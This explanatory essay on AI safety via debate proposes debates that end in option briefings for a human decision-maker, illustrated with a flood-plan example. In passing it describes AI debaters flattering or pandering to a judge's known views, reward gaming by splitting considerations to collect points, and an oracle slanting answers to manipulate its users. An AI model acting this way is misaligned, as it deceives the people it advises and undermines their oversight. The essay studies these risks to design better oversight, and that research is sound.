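# Using AI debate to lay out the options while people keep the value choices

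## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI debate is a method for helping people judge questions too hard for them to judge alone. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, each attacking the other's claims, and the judge decides which did better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems that outperform their supervisors.

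Developers steer AI systems largely by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good from bad. For example, someone who could never make a robot do a backflip can still recognize one. Ratings stop being useful when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but the rater then has to judge whether it is real, and may need help with that too. Repeating this process leads to a debate, in which two systems keep answering each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors scalable oversight.

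### The debate game

The game begins when both AI systems, the debaters, receive a question. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards a debater only for winning.

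The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater trained hard enough to win will end up telling the truth, because an opponent would expose anything else. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) hypothesize that the best play, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, yields true and useful answers. They treat this as something to test, and they expect the outcome to depend on the judge. Debate may reduce the bias of a judge who is willing to adjust, but it may worsen the bias of one who enjoys having it confirmed, since the debaters will learn to confirm it.

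There is also a mathematical argument for why such a simple game might settle very hard questions. It models the judge as a fast procedure H that answers yes or no to a question q. Alone, the judge can settle only questions that H can answer directly. If one debater supplies a supporting statement x, the judge can settle any question whose answer is easy to check once somebody has found it. If an opponent then picks a reply y, the question becomes whether some x survives every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow moderately with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which is roughly everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

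They offer this as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and people are not procedures. But the analogy explains why a debate can be short. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge follows only one path through it. If the debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because a debater who could have won on another path would have taken it. In a first experiment, where programs played every role, debate raised a judge's accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits from 59.4% to 88.9% when the judge could see only six pixels. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) state the result of a recent study with human judges in its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

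### Alaska or Bali

Irving and Askell's example is a personal assistant that helps someone choose a vacation. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. The user, who judges the debate, has some sense of which place sounds better but knows little about either. Red objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, and Bali wins. Red's objection and Blue's answer are both factual claims, and a call to the passport office would settle them the same way for any judge with the same travel date.

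Irving and Askell also sketch a second way the debate could go. Red says that Bali is way too hot, and Blue replies that the user prefers too hot to too cold. Red then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, Blue points out that it is January, and Red loses again. The month and the Alaskan climate are facts, like the passport. Bali's temperature is also a fact, but whether it is "too hot" depends on what this user can enjoy, and Blue's reply succeeds only because it reports the user's preference. If the user preferred too cold to too hot, Alaska might win on the same facts.

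The paper's larger tree of possible moves includes several objections that mix fact and value: the trip costs too much, the user hates jet lag, and there is a business call at a weird time on the first day. One can look up the price and the hour of the call, but it is up to the user to decide how much they matter next to everything else.

None of this does any harm in the example, because the judge is also the traveler. Irving and Askell also assume that the assistant already knows the user's values, so Blue's remark about heat is either correct or incorrect, and the user can tell which.

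### Why value questions strain the design

On a factual question, replacing one competent judge with another should not change the result, and if it does, somebody has made a mistake. On a question of values, the judge also brings weights, meaning how much each goal counts relative to the others, and two judges with different weights are two different procedures. A statement that survives every reply before one judge can fail before the other, even if both followed every step and neither has any fact wrong. The debate may be working as designed, and its winner may still show only which judge the organizers happened to pick.

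Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions with no agreed answer. When they told the debaters that the judge leaned against a model's own stance, the models often switched to the side such a judge would like. The actual judge, a weaker AI model without any assigned outlook, chose the same side of a question in about 78% to 86% of repeated trials, largely regardless of who argued or how. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. However, some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut, and a plainly better option would also win repeatedly. The debaters' switching is still consistent with the worry that, where no answer is correct, they can win by appealing to what they know of the judge's views.

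Following a single path is also a problem, because choosing between policies usually means adding up many considerations (facts, consequences and reasons that bear on the choice), and a debate focuses on one. Irving and colleagues suggest having one debater summarize all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about the general case. Even then, the summary is meant to defend a verdict. A debater has no reason to mention a consideration that won't move this judge, even though it may be the one that matters most to someone else affected by the decision.

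The original design does leave some room for neither option to win. A debater may argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat that claim, the opponent must name an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues classify the claim as a justified admission of ignorance, which seems slightly off for a conflict of values, because a traveler can know everything about both places and still be torn. They also grant that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. Their worry there is whether arguments can move people away from moral sentiments that are wrong to begin with, which presupposes that there is a right answer for the debate to reach.

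Even with more reflection, people may not reach a single verdict. Irving and Askell define the target of alignment using reflective equilibrium, by which they mean the answer a person would give after having every bias pointed out, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Debate is supposed to approximate that answer. Yet they expect disagreements about good and bad to persist even then, between individuals and between cultures, and they cite research tracing political differences to the different weights people put on basic moral considerations. Better argument should remove the disagreements that rest on error, but it is not obvious how it would resolve the rest.

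### Dividing the labor

The proposal is to keep the debate but change its output. In a verdict debate, the kind described so far, the judge ends by declaring one answer the winner. An advisory debate ends in a briefing on the options, their consequences and the tradeoffs between them. The briefing goes to the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the AI works and who has the right to decide. The debaters still argue over facts, because refutation is useful there, but the principal weighs the considerations. For the vacation, the briefing would tell the principal how long a passport takes, what January is like in each place, how much each trip costs and how much sleep they would lose, without recommending a destination.

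Irving and Askell came close to this proposal themselves. They suggest that an AI system that recognizes that a question hinges on disagreement between people can choose an action that is reasonable whichever side one takes, or fall back to further human deliberation. A more general fallback is to do nothing. They admit that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right. For long-term safety, they think it usually is, because delay leaves people roughly where they would have been without a powerful AI, though that doesn't settle whether people can wait. An advisory debate would make the fallback to human deliberation routine and lay out the options for the people deliberating. As in Irving and Askell's version, a person or system would still have to recognize that the question hinges on disagreement between people.

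Oxford Uehiro's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a small working system similar to this proposal, in which language models play the members of an ethics committee, each with a fixed moral outlook or professional role. In the test case, two panels of six debated four rules for allocating scarce ventilators. The panels had four roles in common and two that differed. Both voted four to two for the same rule, which ranks patients by prognosis and breaks ties with a lottery slightly favoring deprived areas and health-service staff. In the first panel, much of the support came from members who objected to taking a ventilator away from a patient already on it. In the second, a legal adviser argued that two of the other rules risked breaking the law, and the nurse and the consequentialist, who had both voted for one of those rules in the first panel, switched to the winning rule. A hospital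 board that saw only the two tallies would miss these reasons, and would not know that part of the second majority depends on a legal claim that a lawyer could check. Oxford Uehiro presents the system as a way of mapping a disagreement, and explicitly not as an oracle that delivers the correct answer.

### An oracle that holds back its recommendation

"Oracle" has a more technical sense in writing on AI safety, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 15* describes an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign as one that acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range.

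In those terms, an advisory debate is an oracle that describes what would follow from each option without recommending one. If the same AI then carries out the principal's choice and waits for the next instruction, it becomes a genie with a preview, meaning that it describes what it will do before doing it. The proposal excludes a sovereign that settles questions of value on its own.

One reason to use two debaters instead of having one oracle write the briefing is that a single oracle might slant its answers to manipulate the people asking, a danger Bostrom raised. According to a blog summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 10* (2020), his possible countermeasure is to build several oracles with different code and compare their answers. Debate also rewards each side for finding what the other left out.

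The reading guide raises an objection that the incentive only partly answers. A briefing can't cover every detail of the future, so the AI must choose which ones to bring up. If it is wrong about what the principal values, and doesn't know how it is wrong, it won't know which details matter to the principal. A preview helps when the AI suspects that some feature of the outcome might bother the principal but isn't sure. An opponent can make previews useful in more cases if it notices things the first debater misses. But Irving and colleagues would keep the sides evenly matched by using two copies of one model, and these may well miss the same things.

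### Training a model and advising a person

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. After training, the AI can simply state its answer without a debate, so the eventual user might never read one. To save human time, they would also train a model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it decide most of the debates, so people would read only a fraction of them.

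That arrangement is awkward for questions of value, because the way the training judges weighed competing values would shape the answers given to everyone afterwards. Recent work on debate as a training method mostly avoids such questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions needed to argue that debate training makes a system safe. The version posted by the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, limits the system to questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgments. *Cognitive Science*, the institute's research agenda on human supervision, assumes that an AI's outputs have a true quality that is knowable in theory. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate as a way of labeling answers for reward, mainly on programming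 and logic problems with checkable solutions, and distinguishes this from debate as assistance to a human. These limits are sensible for training, but they exclude most of what a hospital board or a city council has to decide.

The proposal uses debate to advise a person on a live decision rather than to train a model. The result need not be used as a reward, so a bad briefing spoils one decision but doesn't, by itself, teach a model anything. However, there is no answer key for the final choice, so it is harder to tell whether the advice was good. Evidence from training experiments applies only in part, because a debate that helps a judge spot a bug may do little to help a council decide what it wants.

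Whether to adopt the arrangement depends on three things. The first is whether the division of labor holds. That requires AI debaters to lay out the considerations without weighing them along the way, and principals to then do the weighing. The second is how much of the choice is still the principal's after framing, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves the facts the same. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even a debate with a correct verdict leaves the debaters free to pick which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. That freedom is a side channel in a verdict debate, but in an advisory debate the selection and framing are most of what the principal receives. The third is how much time and competitiveness the arrangement gives up. Somebody has to be there to read, think and consent, and an AI that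 waits for its principal may lose out to one that doesn't.

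## How would a debate work if it ended in a briefing and not a verdict?

Take an invented river town whose council must choose a flood plan. The council is the principal, and two AI debaters advise it. An advisory debate could run in seven steps:

1. The council states the decision. It sets a deadline and a budget, and it names its goals: safety from floods, savings for taxpayers, and community continuity, meaning that neighbors, schools and shops stay together.
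2. The debaters propose options, and the council can add its own. They arrive at four plans: a flood wall (Wall), buying out the houses nearest the river (Relocation), restoring a marsh upstream to soak up floodwater (Wetland), and a smaller version of all three (Mixed).
3. The debaters argue over consequences. One predicts how each plan would do on each goal, and the other attacks any prediction that looks wrong.
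4. The debaters settle the factual disputes they can and mark the rest as uncertain. If they disagree about how high the river rose in 1998, someone can look at the gauge records. Nobody can look up the rainfall in 2060, so the briefing gives both estimates and the reasons for each.
5. The debaters name the value conflicts, where they agree on the facts and the council still has a choice to make. For example, the wall protects more houses than the wetland but costs much more.
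6. The debaters remove dominated options. Suppose someone had also proposed a lower wall that costs as much as the full one, protects fewer houses and does no more for the community. Nobody who cares only about these three goals has a reason to choose it.
7. The council reads the briefing, weighs the goals and decides. It can send the briefing back with questions first.

The argument over consequences is the biggest change from a verdict debate. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who switches to another line of argument loses, but a briefing has to cover every line that matters. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a mathematical game and note that a question with several dimensions can be split into separate debates, one for each dimension. Four plans and three goals make twelve such debates, including one about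 what the wall would cost. Each can still end in a verdict, because the answer doesn't depend on the council's priorities.

### Scores and weights

Researchers who build AI systems for problems with several goals use a formal version of the same idea. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) applies it to policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation, but the definitions work equally well for a list of plans.

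Each option a has a vector of outcomes v(a) = (v₁(a), ..., v_d(a)), with one number for each of the d goals. The principal's weights w₁, ..., w_d are positive and add up to 1. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total(a) = w₁v₁(a) + ... + w_d v_d(a)

Suppose the twelve debates produce the following scores from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The last two columns give each plan's total under two sets of weights, listed in the order safety, savings, continuity.

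| Plan | Safety | Savings | Continuity | Total at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Total at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 8 | 3 | 7 | **6.8** | 6.2 |
| Relocation | 9 | 2 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Wetland | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.2 | **6.8** |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A council member with the first set of weights chooses Wall, which has a weighted total of 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.8. A colleague with the second set chooses Wetland, which also totals 6.8 under those weights. They can agree on every score in the table and still vote differently.

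The briefing can show the council which weights would change the best option. If savings and continuity count equally, Wetland wins when safety has less than half the total weight, Wall wins when it has between half and three quarters, and Relocation wins above that. So the council needs to decide whether safety matters more than the other two goals combined and, if so, whether it matters more than three times as much. It doesn't need to choose between weights like 0.55 and 0.65, both of which favor Wall.

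Having the adviser pick sensible weights and report the best plan has several problems, even if it seems easier. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to building AI systems this way. Engineers usually guess some weights, see what the system does, and adjust them until the behavior looks acceptable. They never see most of the alternatives, so they may stop far from the best one. The weights are also hard to interpret, because doubling the weight on power output doesn't double the power a plant produces. And when engineers guess the weights for a reservoir, they are guessing what the government wants, which Hayes and colleagues describe as "putting decision power where it does not belong".

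A single total also makes advice harder to question. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. A robot that tracks only a total can answer that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower, while one that tracks each goal can answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner might then reply that the robot overestimates the risk to the dog, which is a factual correction, or accept the estimate but think the risk was worth taking, which is a disagreement about values.

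The council may not need to state any weights. Roijers and colleagues describe a decision support scenario, in which software computes a set of good options and users pick one by whatever informal reasoning they like. The researchers think it is often much harder to weigh hypothetical tradeoffs than to choose between actual alternatives. For example, planners may be unable to say what a beautiful view is worth but still know whether they want the train line that would block it. Stating weights is even harder for a committee whose members have different priorities.

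### Which options belong in the briefing

If the adviser doesn't know the weights, it can present every option that some acceptable weighting would pick. Let W be the set of weightings that the principal regards as acceptable. An option a belongs in the briefing if there is some w in W for which no other option has a higher total:

∃w ∈ W such that for every option b, w·v(a) ≥ w·v(b)

Here w·v(a) is the weighted sum from before. Roijers and colleagues call the options that pass this test the undominated set. When several options tie, a smaller coverage set, which contains at least one best option for every weighting, is enough.

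If W includes all positive weights, the town's list is Wall, Relocation and Wetland. If the council says that safety should never count for more than half, only Wall and Wetland remain. Narrowing W is therefore a value judgment, and an adviser that does it without being asked has made part of the council's decision.

Mixed is missing from both lists, even though no other plan dominates it. It saves more money than Wall or Relocation and is safer than Wetland, but it doesn't come first under any positive weights. Three eighths of Wall's scores plus five eighths of Wetland's gives about (6.1, 6.1, 7.6), which is higher than Mixed on every goal. This blend therefore has a higher total than Mixed under any positive weights, so at least one of Wall and Wetland must too.

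Now suppose the council wants no goal to score below 6. Wall fails on savings, Wetland fails on safety, and Relocation fails on both savings and continuity, so only Mixed is left. That is a reasonable requirement, but a weighted sum can't express it, because it always lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another. An adviser that drops Mixed because no weights select it has therefore ruled out a minimum for every goal before the council could choose one.

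Roijers and colleagues give a similar example. A mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site that has both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if it wouldn't score highest under any weighted sum of the two minerals.

The adviser can avoid this problem by removing only dominated options. Option a dominates option b if a scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The options that remain are called the Pareto front, and all four of the town's plans are on it. Removing dominated options is safe under the weak assumption that more of any goal is better when nothing else changes.

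However, the Pareto front can be very long. Four plans fit on a page, but a reservoir operator may have thousands of possible schedules. Hayes and colleagues suggest showing the user everything when the set is small. For larger sets, they describe methods in which the user compares options and the answers are used to model the user's preferences. The AI is then estimating the principal's values again, and its estimate affects which options the principal sees.

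In some problems a system could choose among options at random, and then the shorter list is enough. A lottery with a three-eighths chance of Wall and a five-eighths chance of Wetland has a better average score than Mixed on every goal. Hayes and colleagues warn that averages are the wrong measure when people live with a single outcome, and they expect that patients would object to having their medicine chosen at random. An operator who sets water levels every season might care about the average over many years. The town builds only once, and after the lottery it would have either a savings score of 3 or a safety score of 5.

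Even the dominance test depends on the list of goals. Suppose the briefing leaves out continuity. A council that put 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on savings keeps the same ratio between them, so its weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Relocation then gets 7.25 and Wall gets 6.75, so the choice moves from Wall to Relocation although every remaining number is correct. Adding a goal can matter as much. The lower wall from the sixth step is dominated on three goals, but it may deserve a place in the briefing if residents also care about their view of the river.

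### Why opposed advocates may uncover more

One neutral adviser could fill in the table alone. Economists have studied when it is better to hire two advocates with opposite goals. The best-known argument is in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

In the model, a decision maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and a good reason for B, and finding either one takes effort. If only one reason turns up, the decision maker follows it. If both turn up, they cancel out, and the decision maker keeps the status quo. The decision maker can't verify how hard anyone searched or write a contract that depends on the evidence, so pay can depend only on the final decision. An adviser who finds evidence on both sides therefore earns the same as one who finds nothing.

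As an invented example, suppose each search costs the searcher 1 and has a 30% chance of finding something. A single adviser gets a bonus if the town moves away from the status quo. Searching one side gives the adviser a 30% chance of the bonus, and searching both gives a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the bonus requires exactly one find. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, since it may turn up something that cancels the first find. The bonus must therefore be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to make the second search worthwhile. At that minimum, the adviser expects to earn 3.5 for work that costs 2.

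With two advocates, one earns a bonus only if the town chooses A, and the other only if it chooses B. Each has a 21% chance of winning if both search and no chance without searching, so a bonus of about 4.8 is enough to make searching worthwhile. Together they expect to earn 2, which just covers their costs. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, a single adviser would gain nothing from the second search, and no bonus of this kind would persuade that adviser to do both.

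An AI developer could face a similar problem when training a single adviser. If the reward depends on whether the advice leads to action, the adviser may learn not to look for evidence against its recommendation. But this argument for using advocates assumes that rewards depend on decisions. A developer who could reward an adviser directly for finding evidence would have less need for advocates, or would need them for a different reason, such as catching each other's mistakes.

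In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts study a different problem, in which the interested parties already have the information and can hide it but can't falsify it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the result in *Competition in Persuasion*, writing that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Beniers and colleagues explain why this helps an unsophisticated principal, who learns only what somebody reports. A sophisticated principal understands the parties' motives and can also draw conclusions from their silence.

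So in the town's debate, if the marsh would take fifteen years to work, the debater arguing for Wall will probably bring it up. But there may be facts that neither debater has a reason to mention. If all four plans rely on the same outdated rainfall model, for example, pointing this out damages every plan about equally and may not help either side. The argument also assumes that nobody can get away with lying, so it depends on the factual checks in the fourth step.

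Competition can even reduce the information people get. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies that can each publish test results for their own drug or stay silent. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If both companies publish, each sells to 34% of patients, and if both stay silent, each sells to 25%. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%. So both stay silent, although both would earn more if both published. If each company could also publish results about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. For the same reason, every debater should be able to investigate the opponent's plan as well as its own.

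Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can drown out the others with useless messages. This assumption suits an ideal reader who processes everything effortlessly, but not a council member with eighty pages to read before the meeting.

The effect of adding a second advocate also depends on whether disclosing or hiding evidence is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advocates who each hold their own evidence and may hide it but can't lie. When disclosing and hiding are both free, adding a second advocate doesn't change what the first reveals. When disclosing is costly, each advocate reveals less if the other reveals more. A decision maker reads silence pessimistically, but an advocate with moderately good evidence expects the other side's evidence to correct this, and so has less reason to disclose. The decision maker can end up worse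 off with two opposed advocates than with one. When hiding evidence is costly, the effect reverses, and a second advocate always helps.

A strict word limit in a debate resembles a disclosure cost, because words used on one point can't be used on another. A penalty for omissions discovered later is a concealment cost. On this model, the town should worry about tight word limits and favor the penalty. Another difficulty is that several experts may each do less research because they rely on what the others find, as *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) reports from earlier work by Kartik, Lee and Suen. A principal may then prefer a single biased expert.

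In some models, it is also better for the advocates to go one after the other. Beniers and colleagues note that if both search at once and one finds evidence early, the other may give up, since the best remaining outcome is the status quo. The principal can keep the other working by paying for the status quo too, but this costs more and pays some advocates for doing nothing. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the principal can set the second reward according to what the first one found, but the decision is slower or less research gets done. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that when opposed advocates speak publicly and in turn, the first report determines how strong a case the second must make, and in the efficient equilibrium both tell the truth.

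Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that taking turns can also backfire, because each party may stay quiet to avoid prompting the other to reveal something damaging. Debaters with strictly opposed rewards are less likely to do this, since they can't both prefer silence to full disclosure. The town could then have one debater present a plan and the other answer, and switch the order for the next plan.

### What should the debaters try to maximize?

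These models give each advocate something to win. An advisory debate has no winner, so the debaters need some other way to learn what makes a good briefing.

The obvious substitute is the council's decision. The debater for Wall would earn a reward if the council chose Wall, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. This would give both debaters a strong reason to search, but it would also make the council the judge in an ordinary verdict debate. Over many such decisions, the debaters would be trained to win votes by whatever means work on councils, including flattery and alarm, though their briefing might still look neutral.

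#### Rewarding relevant considerations

Another option is to reward debaters for raising considerations that the principal endorses as relevant. After reading the briefing, the council would mark each consideration as relevant or not. A debater would gain a point for each relevant consideration it raised first and lose a point for each of its claims that its opponent refuted. Training could stay zero-sum if each debater's reward were its own score minus the other's. The debater for Wall would then have a reason to mention the wall's disadvantages before its opponent did.

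Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, suggest feedback that is more detailed than a thumbs up or down. In one of their pairings, an AI advocate presents evidence, tradeoffs and alternatives, and a human judge evaluates them. The user could say that an assumption is wrong, that the information is incomplete or that an implication is missing. A debater would learn much more from this than from a single score. However, *Rationalize* proposes this design without testing it in an experiment, and people can only report that something is missing if they have some idea of what it is.

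The principal's values still affect the briefing when the principal judges which points are relevant. Suppose a debater points out that Relocation would force out many renters, while the buyout money would go to their landlords. A council of homeowners might mark this as irrelevant, and debaters trained on such feedback would stop mentioning renters. The council has the right to decide, and arguably to ignore the point, but it might have cared after hearing from a few renters. The training would make this less likely by removing the point from future briefings. Having a wider group judge relevance would help, but somebody would have to choose the group.

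Counting points causes another problem. A debater could split one consideration about construction noise into five, for noise in the morning, noise near the school and so on, and collect five rewards. The principal could counter this by giving more points for more important considerations, but would then be doing much of the weighing that was supposed to come after the briefing.

#### A second debate about the briefing

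Alternatively, the debaters could hold a second debate on whether the briefing is complete and fair. One debater writes the briefing, and the other tries to find something important that it leaves out or misrepresents. The writer answers, and a judge rules for one side. Because this debate has a winner, the training can work as it does in a verdict debate, but neither debater gains from getting a particular plan chosen.

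The judge wouldn't have to check the whole briefing. Irving and colleagues discuss debates about answers as long as a hundred-page report, in which debaters reveal only the small parts they disagree about. Here the critic might write, "The briefing never mentions what happens to the school." The critic also has a reason to look for considerations that the council would never have thought of, and that feedback from the council alone would therefore miss.

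Kovařík and Carey give a condition under which something like this works. In their simplified debates, each argument reveals one feature of the world, and the judge updates correctly on everything revealed. If the answer depends on at most N features and each debater has N turns, optimal play leads to the truth, since either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. This guarantee fails if there are fewer turns than relevant features. A flood plan can affect hundreds of things, so a short debate can't establish that a briefing covers all of them.

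Any readable briefing leaves some things out, so the judge needs a rule for which omissions matter. One possible rule is that an omission matters if including the missing item would change the best plan under some weighting the council accepts. By this rule, leaving out continuity clearly matters, since it moved the choice from Wall to Relocation. But the rule is too strict without a tolerance. If the council gives safety half of the weight and splits the rest evenly, Wall and Wetland tie at 6.5, so correcting either score by a tenth of a point would decide between them. Mixed is a problem for this rule too, because a test based only on weights would never count its omission as important.

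Fairness is harder still to define. Relocation wins only if safety gets most of the weight, so it is unclear whether it should get a quarter of the briefing or a paragraph. Equal space might make an unusual choice look mainstream, but a single paragraph might lead a very cautious council to overlook the plan it wants. The order and wording can also influence readers, even when nothing is missing. A judge who prefers Wetland may sincerely think a briefing with more pages on Wetland is fairer. The judge's preference would then have less influence than if the judge chose the plan outright, but the council would find it harder to notice.

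Rewarding endorsed considerations lets the principal judge what is relevant, but it misses anything nobody raises. The second debate is better at finding omissions, but a judge decides which ones are important. A developer could combine the two by keeping ordinary verdicts for the twelve factual debates and rewarding a critic for finding omissions. Before the debate starts, the council would set the standard for an important omission by listing its goals, any minimum scores it insists on, and the people whose interests count. It would also need to be able to add to the list later, because it may not have thought of some groups, such as renters, when it wrote the list.

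## Can the factual part of a decision be separated from the value part?

An advisory debate works only if the debaters can argue about consequences without deciding which consequences matter most. The closest human precedent is the Science Court, a proposal for settling the scientific disputes behind public decisions. Scientists on opposite sides would argue before other scientists, who would rule on the facts and leave the policy to officials.

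### The Science Court

Arthur Kantrowitz, the head of an American research laboratory, proposed the science court in 1967 as the Institution for Scientific Judgment. Journalists later gave it the shorter name. At the time, officials got much of their scientific advice from committees. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz distrusted committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, keep the judges independent of the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination.

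In 1976, a task force chaired by Kantrowitz and set up by President Ford's administration recommended an experiment. Each side would submit a list of factual claims, and a neutral referee would find out which ones the other side accepted. The accepted claims would go into the final report. The two sides would argue about the rest at a public hearing, where each could question the other's evidence. The judges would be scientists from neighboring fields, who could follow the argument but had not worked on the disputed question. They would rule on the contested claims, say where nobody knew enough to rule, and perhaps suggest research. Kantrowitz (1977) adds in *Science Court Experiment* that any finding would stand only until new evidence arrived.

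Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, gives the example of saccharin. The court could decide whether saccharin causes cancer in people, how often and under what circumstances, but would not recommend whether to ban it.

Critics attacked the plan even before the task force held its public meeting in September 1976. The physicist Barry Casper asked whether it was possible to choose the significant questions without making political and value judgments, and answered, "In general it is not." He also thought separating facts from values was undesirable, because the facts matter only in combination with everything else at stake. Other critics, some of whom compared the court to the trial of Galileo, worried that any judge competent to follow a dispute would probably already have a view on it. They also worried that the public might treat the findings as final and miss the qualifications.

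Casper's objection also applies when AI systems replace the human advocates, because somebody still has to choose the questions. In the flood-plan example, the debaters argued about safety, savings and community continuity because the council had named those goals.

Nobody ran the full experiment. Twenty-eight scientific organizations had endorsed a test by January 1977, but Jimmy Carter replaced Ford that month and the new administration had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota then suggested a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents until 1978, but they never agreed on a procedure. Critics took this as proof that the idea didn't work. Kantrowitz replied that nobody had used the procedure in Minnesota. He said the threat of a science court had helped elsewhere, by bringing together the two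 sides of a dispute over routine breast x-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies had changed their recommendation.

*Pursuing Transparency Through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes two explanations for the science court's failure. Kantrowitz, who proposed it, said that elected officials had no interest in something "intended to limit their flexibility to state the scientific facts as they wanted". A 1993 federal report said the idea withered largely because it is doubtful that anyone can separate scientific issues from policy issues, particularly when people are assessing risks in an emotional dispute. The method might work for a principal who wants it if Kantrowitz is right, but it would fail even then if the federal report is right.

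### Small trials and a harder case

Allan Mazur, a sociologist who served on the task force, tested part of the procedure himself. In the 1970s he refereed a dispute between scientists about whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines harm people. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the test. Marino and Becker, the scientists warning of a hazard, claimed in their first list that the fields can cause biological effects, that such effects are likely near high-voltage lines, and that nobody can show these effects to be harmless. Most of the four experts on the other side called the list vague and untestable. To refute the first claim, for example, they would have had to prove that the fields never affect anyone in any way.

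Marino and Becker then wrote a better list. They predicted that people exposed to the field of a particular kind of line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, behavior, and heart and nerve function, and they named ways to measure each. A study could show this to be false. The exchange also revealed that one expert on the other side had never held the view Marino and Becker attributed to him.

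But one expert found the revised list almost impossible to judge, because its authors could always propose another indicator if the first ones showed nothing. The trial ended when the experts who thought the lines were safe refused to debate. One feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, reports the same pattern in every trial: the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. AI debate removes this obstacle because a developer can assign a debater to each side, but the principal still has to want the debate.

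Kantrowitz ran a few similar hearings at universities, on subjects such as the chemical leak at Love Canal in New York State and the "Star Wars" missile defense system. Mazur concludes from all these trials that separating facts from policy was never a serious problem. People could discuss whether the leaked chemicals had made the neighbors ill without discussing what anyone should do for them. He also found that few factual disagreements remained by the end, and that existing data could not settle those. He would therefore drop the judges and publish two lists, one of facts that both sides accept and one of claims they still dispute.

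These trials are weak evidence, because people who had designed the procedure ran it, mostly in seminars where little was at stake. But Mazur's goal is more modest than the one his critics attack. He grants that every statement involves some evaluation, and wants to remove only the blatant kind, where people report different facts because they favor different policies. He thinks values that all the contending groups share can stay, because they cause no trouble. That is less reassuring when some affected people, like the renters in the flood-plan example, are not among those groups.

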